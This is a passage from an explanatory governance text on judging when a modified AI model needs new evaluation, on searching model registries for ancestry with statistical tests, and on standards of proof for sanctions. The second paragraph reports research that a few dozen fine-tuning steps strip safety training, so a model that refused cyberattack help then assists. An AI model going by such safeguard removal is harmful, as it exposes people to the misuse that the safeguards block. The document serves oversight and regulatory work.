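A safety regulator often wants to know whether a model is different enough from an earlier one to need its own evaluation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises this question for model registries, which are official lists of models and the companies responsible for them. Shared origin doesn't answer the question, because a lower-precision copy of Llama 2 and a version trained on hundreds of billions of additional tokens both derive from Llama 2. A regulator might accept the old evaluation for the lower-precision copy after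 a brief check, but require a new one for the further-trained version.

The amount of training is also an imperfect guide. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone the safeguards produced by leading safety-training and unlearning methods. Even safeguards that resisted thousands of steps might not help much, since an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Such fine-tuning uses far less than one third of the original compute, yet it could turn a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack into one that helps. A company might use much more compute to teach a model another language without making it more dangerous.

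For this reason, some researchers recommend measuring behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine two approaches in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. An evaluator can directly compare the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, or use indirect measures, such as the amount of data or compute used in the modification. The study belongs to a series that, according to the European Commission (2025), informed the guidelines. The one-third rule is an indirect measure, which makes it easier to apply in advance than a comparison of behaviour, but it will miss dangerous changes that take little compute.

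Comparing behaviour also has a weakness, because the result depends on which questions the evaluator asks. Two models may give the same answers to 1,000 general questions but very different answers when someone asks for help with a pathogen. An evaluator who knows which model the descendant was built from can choose better questions. If safety training suppressed a known dangerous ability in the parent, the first thing to check is whether that ability is still suppressed in the descendant.

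An independence test helps evaluators decide which earlier evaluations are relevant. If a model matches a thoroughly evaluated parent, the evaluator can concentrate on what has changed. If it matches nothing, the evaluator has no earlier results to rely on. Errors have different consequences here than in a copyright dispute. A false match could lead a regulator to skip tests that an unrelated model needed, while a missed match would usually only cause unnecessary work.

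Independence from a model that has already been evaluated is no reason to skip an evaluation. A second model trained with the same data and methods but a new seed might have the same dangerous abilities as the first. Evaluators could reasonably expect similar results, but they would have to test the second model to confirm them.

### Searching a registry

The laws described above do little to record ancestry. Under the amended RAISE Act, large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of a model changes or the information materially changes. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but the provision doesn't require it to list the models from which the company's own models derive. Developers rarely volunteer information on provenance techniques. Casper and colleagues found no mention of using such techniques for safety in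 the technical reports for 16 prominent open-weight models, including image and video generators.

A regulator could instead search for a model's relatives among all public models. Casper and colleagues note that testing a single pair is computationally cheap, but that mapping a platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving every day. The number of comparisons also creates a statistical problem. Suppose an examiner compares one model with two million others and flags every p-value below 0.01. If all the models are unrelated to it, the expected number of false alarms is

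2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000.

Even if the model had 500 real relatives and the test found them all, only about 2.4% of the flagged models would be related to it. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, the examiner would need a threshold of 0.05 divided by two million, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. This Bonferroni correction works even when the comparisons are not independent.

The table shows how the threshold changes with the size of the search. The last column gives the Spearman correlation that a matching test would need in a single block with 11,008 hidden units, the number in Llama 2 7B.

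| Search | Comparisons | Expected false alarms at 0.01 | Threshold for a 5% overall error rate | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One declared parent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| A database of 150 base models | 150 | 1.5 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.032 |
| Two million public models | 2 million | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.052 |
| Every pair among two million models | 2 trillion | 20 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.072 |

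The correlation needed to pass rises slowly as the threshold gets stricter, so a strict threshold reduces a good test's power very little. Ordinary fine-tunes have correlations far above 0.072. The choice of method matters more than the strictness of the threshold. A test that uses shuffled copies would need about 40 million of them for each of the two million comparisons to reach a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The matching test doesn't need new copies for each comparison. Checking its threshold would take several hundred million random orders of 11,008 numbers, but the examiner could generate them once and use the results for every pair of layers of that width.

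Nobody knows how often the activation-matching test would return a value below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ by chance, but an examiner could still use the test to rank candidates for closer inspection.

False alarms would probably also come in groups, because the two million models include many fine-tunes of a few popular bases. If the examiner's model resembled one base by chance, it might also resemble thousands of that base's descendants. The average would still be 20,000 false alarms, but a single search could produce far fewer or far more. Comparing the model with one representative of each known family would avoid much of this repetition and require much less computing.

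The task would be easier still if developers had to name each model's parent when registering it, because an examiner could then check that one pair at a threshold of 0.05 or lower. The examiner would need the full search only if the developer claimed that the model had no parent or if the declared parent didn't match. Developers would have to list every parent of a merged model, and the registry would need a separate field for models whose outputs they had used in training.

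Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods of reconstructing ancestry mostly assume a single parent, handle distillation and differing architectures poorly, and don't measure how much each parent contributed. They add that these methods would also have to withstand developers who conceal a model's origin. A registry based on declarations would avoid some of these problems for honest developers, but it would need investigations and penalties for dishonest ones.

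### Standards of proof

How much evidence an examiner needs depends on what will happen to the developer. In screening, a match should lead only to a closer look. A regulator can then accept many false alarms to miss fewer related models, as long as it has enough staff to check the matches. Even next-token agreement would be good enough to choose which companies to ask for weights. The regulator shouldn't publish the list of flagged models, because doing so would harm developers who were wrongly flagged.

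A sanction requires much more, because losing a place in a national programme can do lasting damage to a company, and a repeat violation of New York's act can cost up to $3 million. Before penalising a developer for undisclosed copying, an agency should take the precautions against false accusations described earlier. It should also use an exact test with a threshold such as one in a million, corrected for the number of comparisons, and have a second examiner repeat the test. The developer needs access to the files and a chance to offer another explanation, such as a shared seed or a common parent.

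The European Commission presumes that a model past the 10²⁵ threshold has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to supply evidence to the contrary. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. An agency could similarly treat a very small p-value as a reason to presume shared origin and ask the developer to explain the result. The agency could not fairly presume copying just because a developer had not kept perfect training records, at least unless the rules had required those records from the beginning.

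The standard of proof in court depends on the kind of case. A claimant in an ordinary civil case in the United States or England has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Neither standard translates directly into a p-value, because the court also has to consider how plausible copying was before the test was run.

If the other evidence puts the probability of a shared origin at 1% and the test always detects a real relationship, a match at a threshold of 0.01 raises that probability to about 50%, barely enough for a civil claim. A match at a threshold of one in a million would raise it to 99.99% if chance were the only possible source of error.

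But the examiner might have tested the wrong file, or the accuser might have tampered with the reference. If the probability of a false match from such causes is one in a thousand, and the starting probability of a shared origin is 1%, even a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ raises that probability to only about 91%. Once the p-value is far below one in a thousand, reducing it further adds almost nothing, and the court will learn more from a reliable record of where the files came from. Other evidence of copying, such as leftover names in the code, would also raise the starting probability.

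American federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific expert evidence consider, among other things, whether the method has been tested and has a known error rate. The constrained tests have an advantage because their false positive rate follows from stated assumptions that an opposing expert can examine. An expert using activation matching would have to defend an error rate estimated from a small collection of models, and one using a similarity score would have to defend the choice of baseline.

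A court that is certain two models share an origin must still determine which came first, whether a licence allowed the copying and whether the defendant met its conditions. To set damages, it may also have to decide how much of the model's value came from the copied weights. That would be difficult for Composer 2, since Cursor says that three quarters of the compute was its own.
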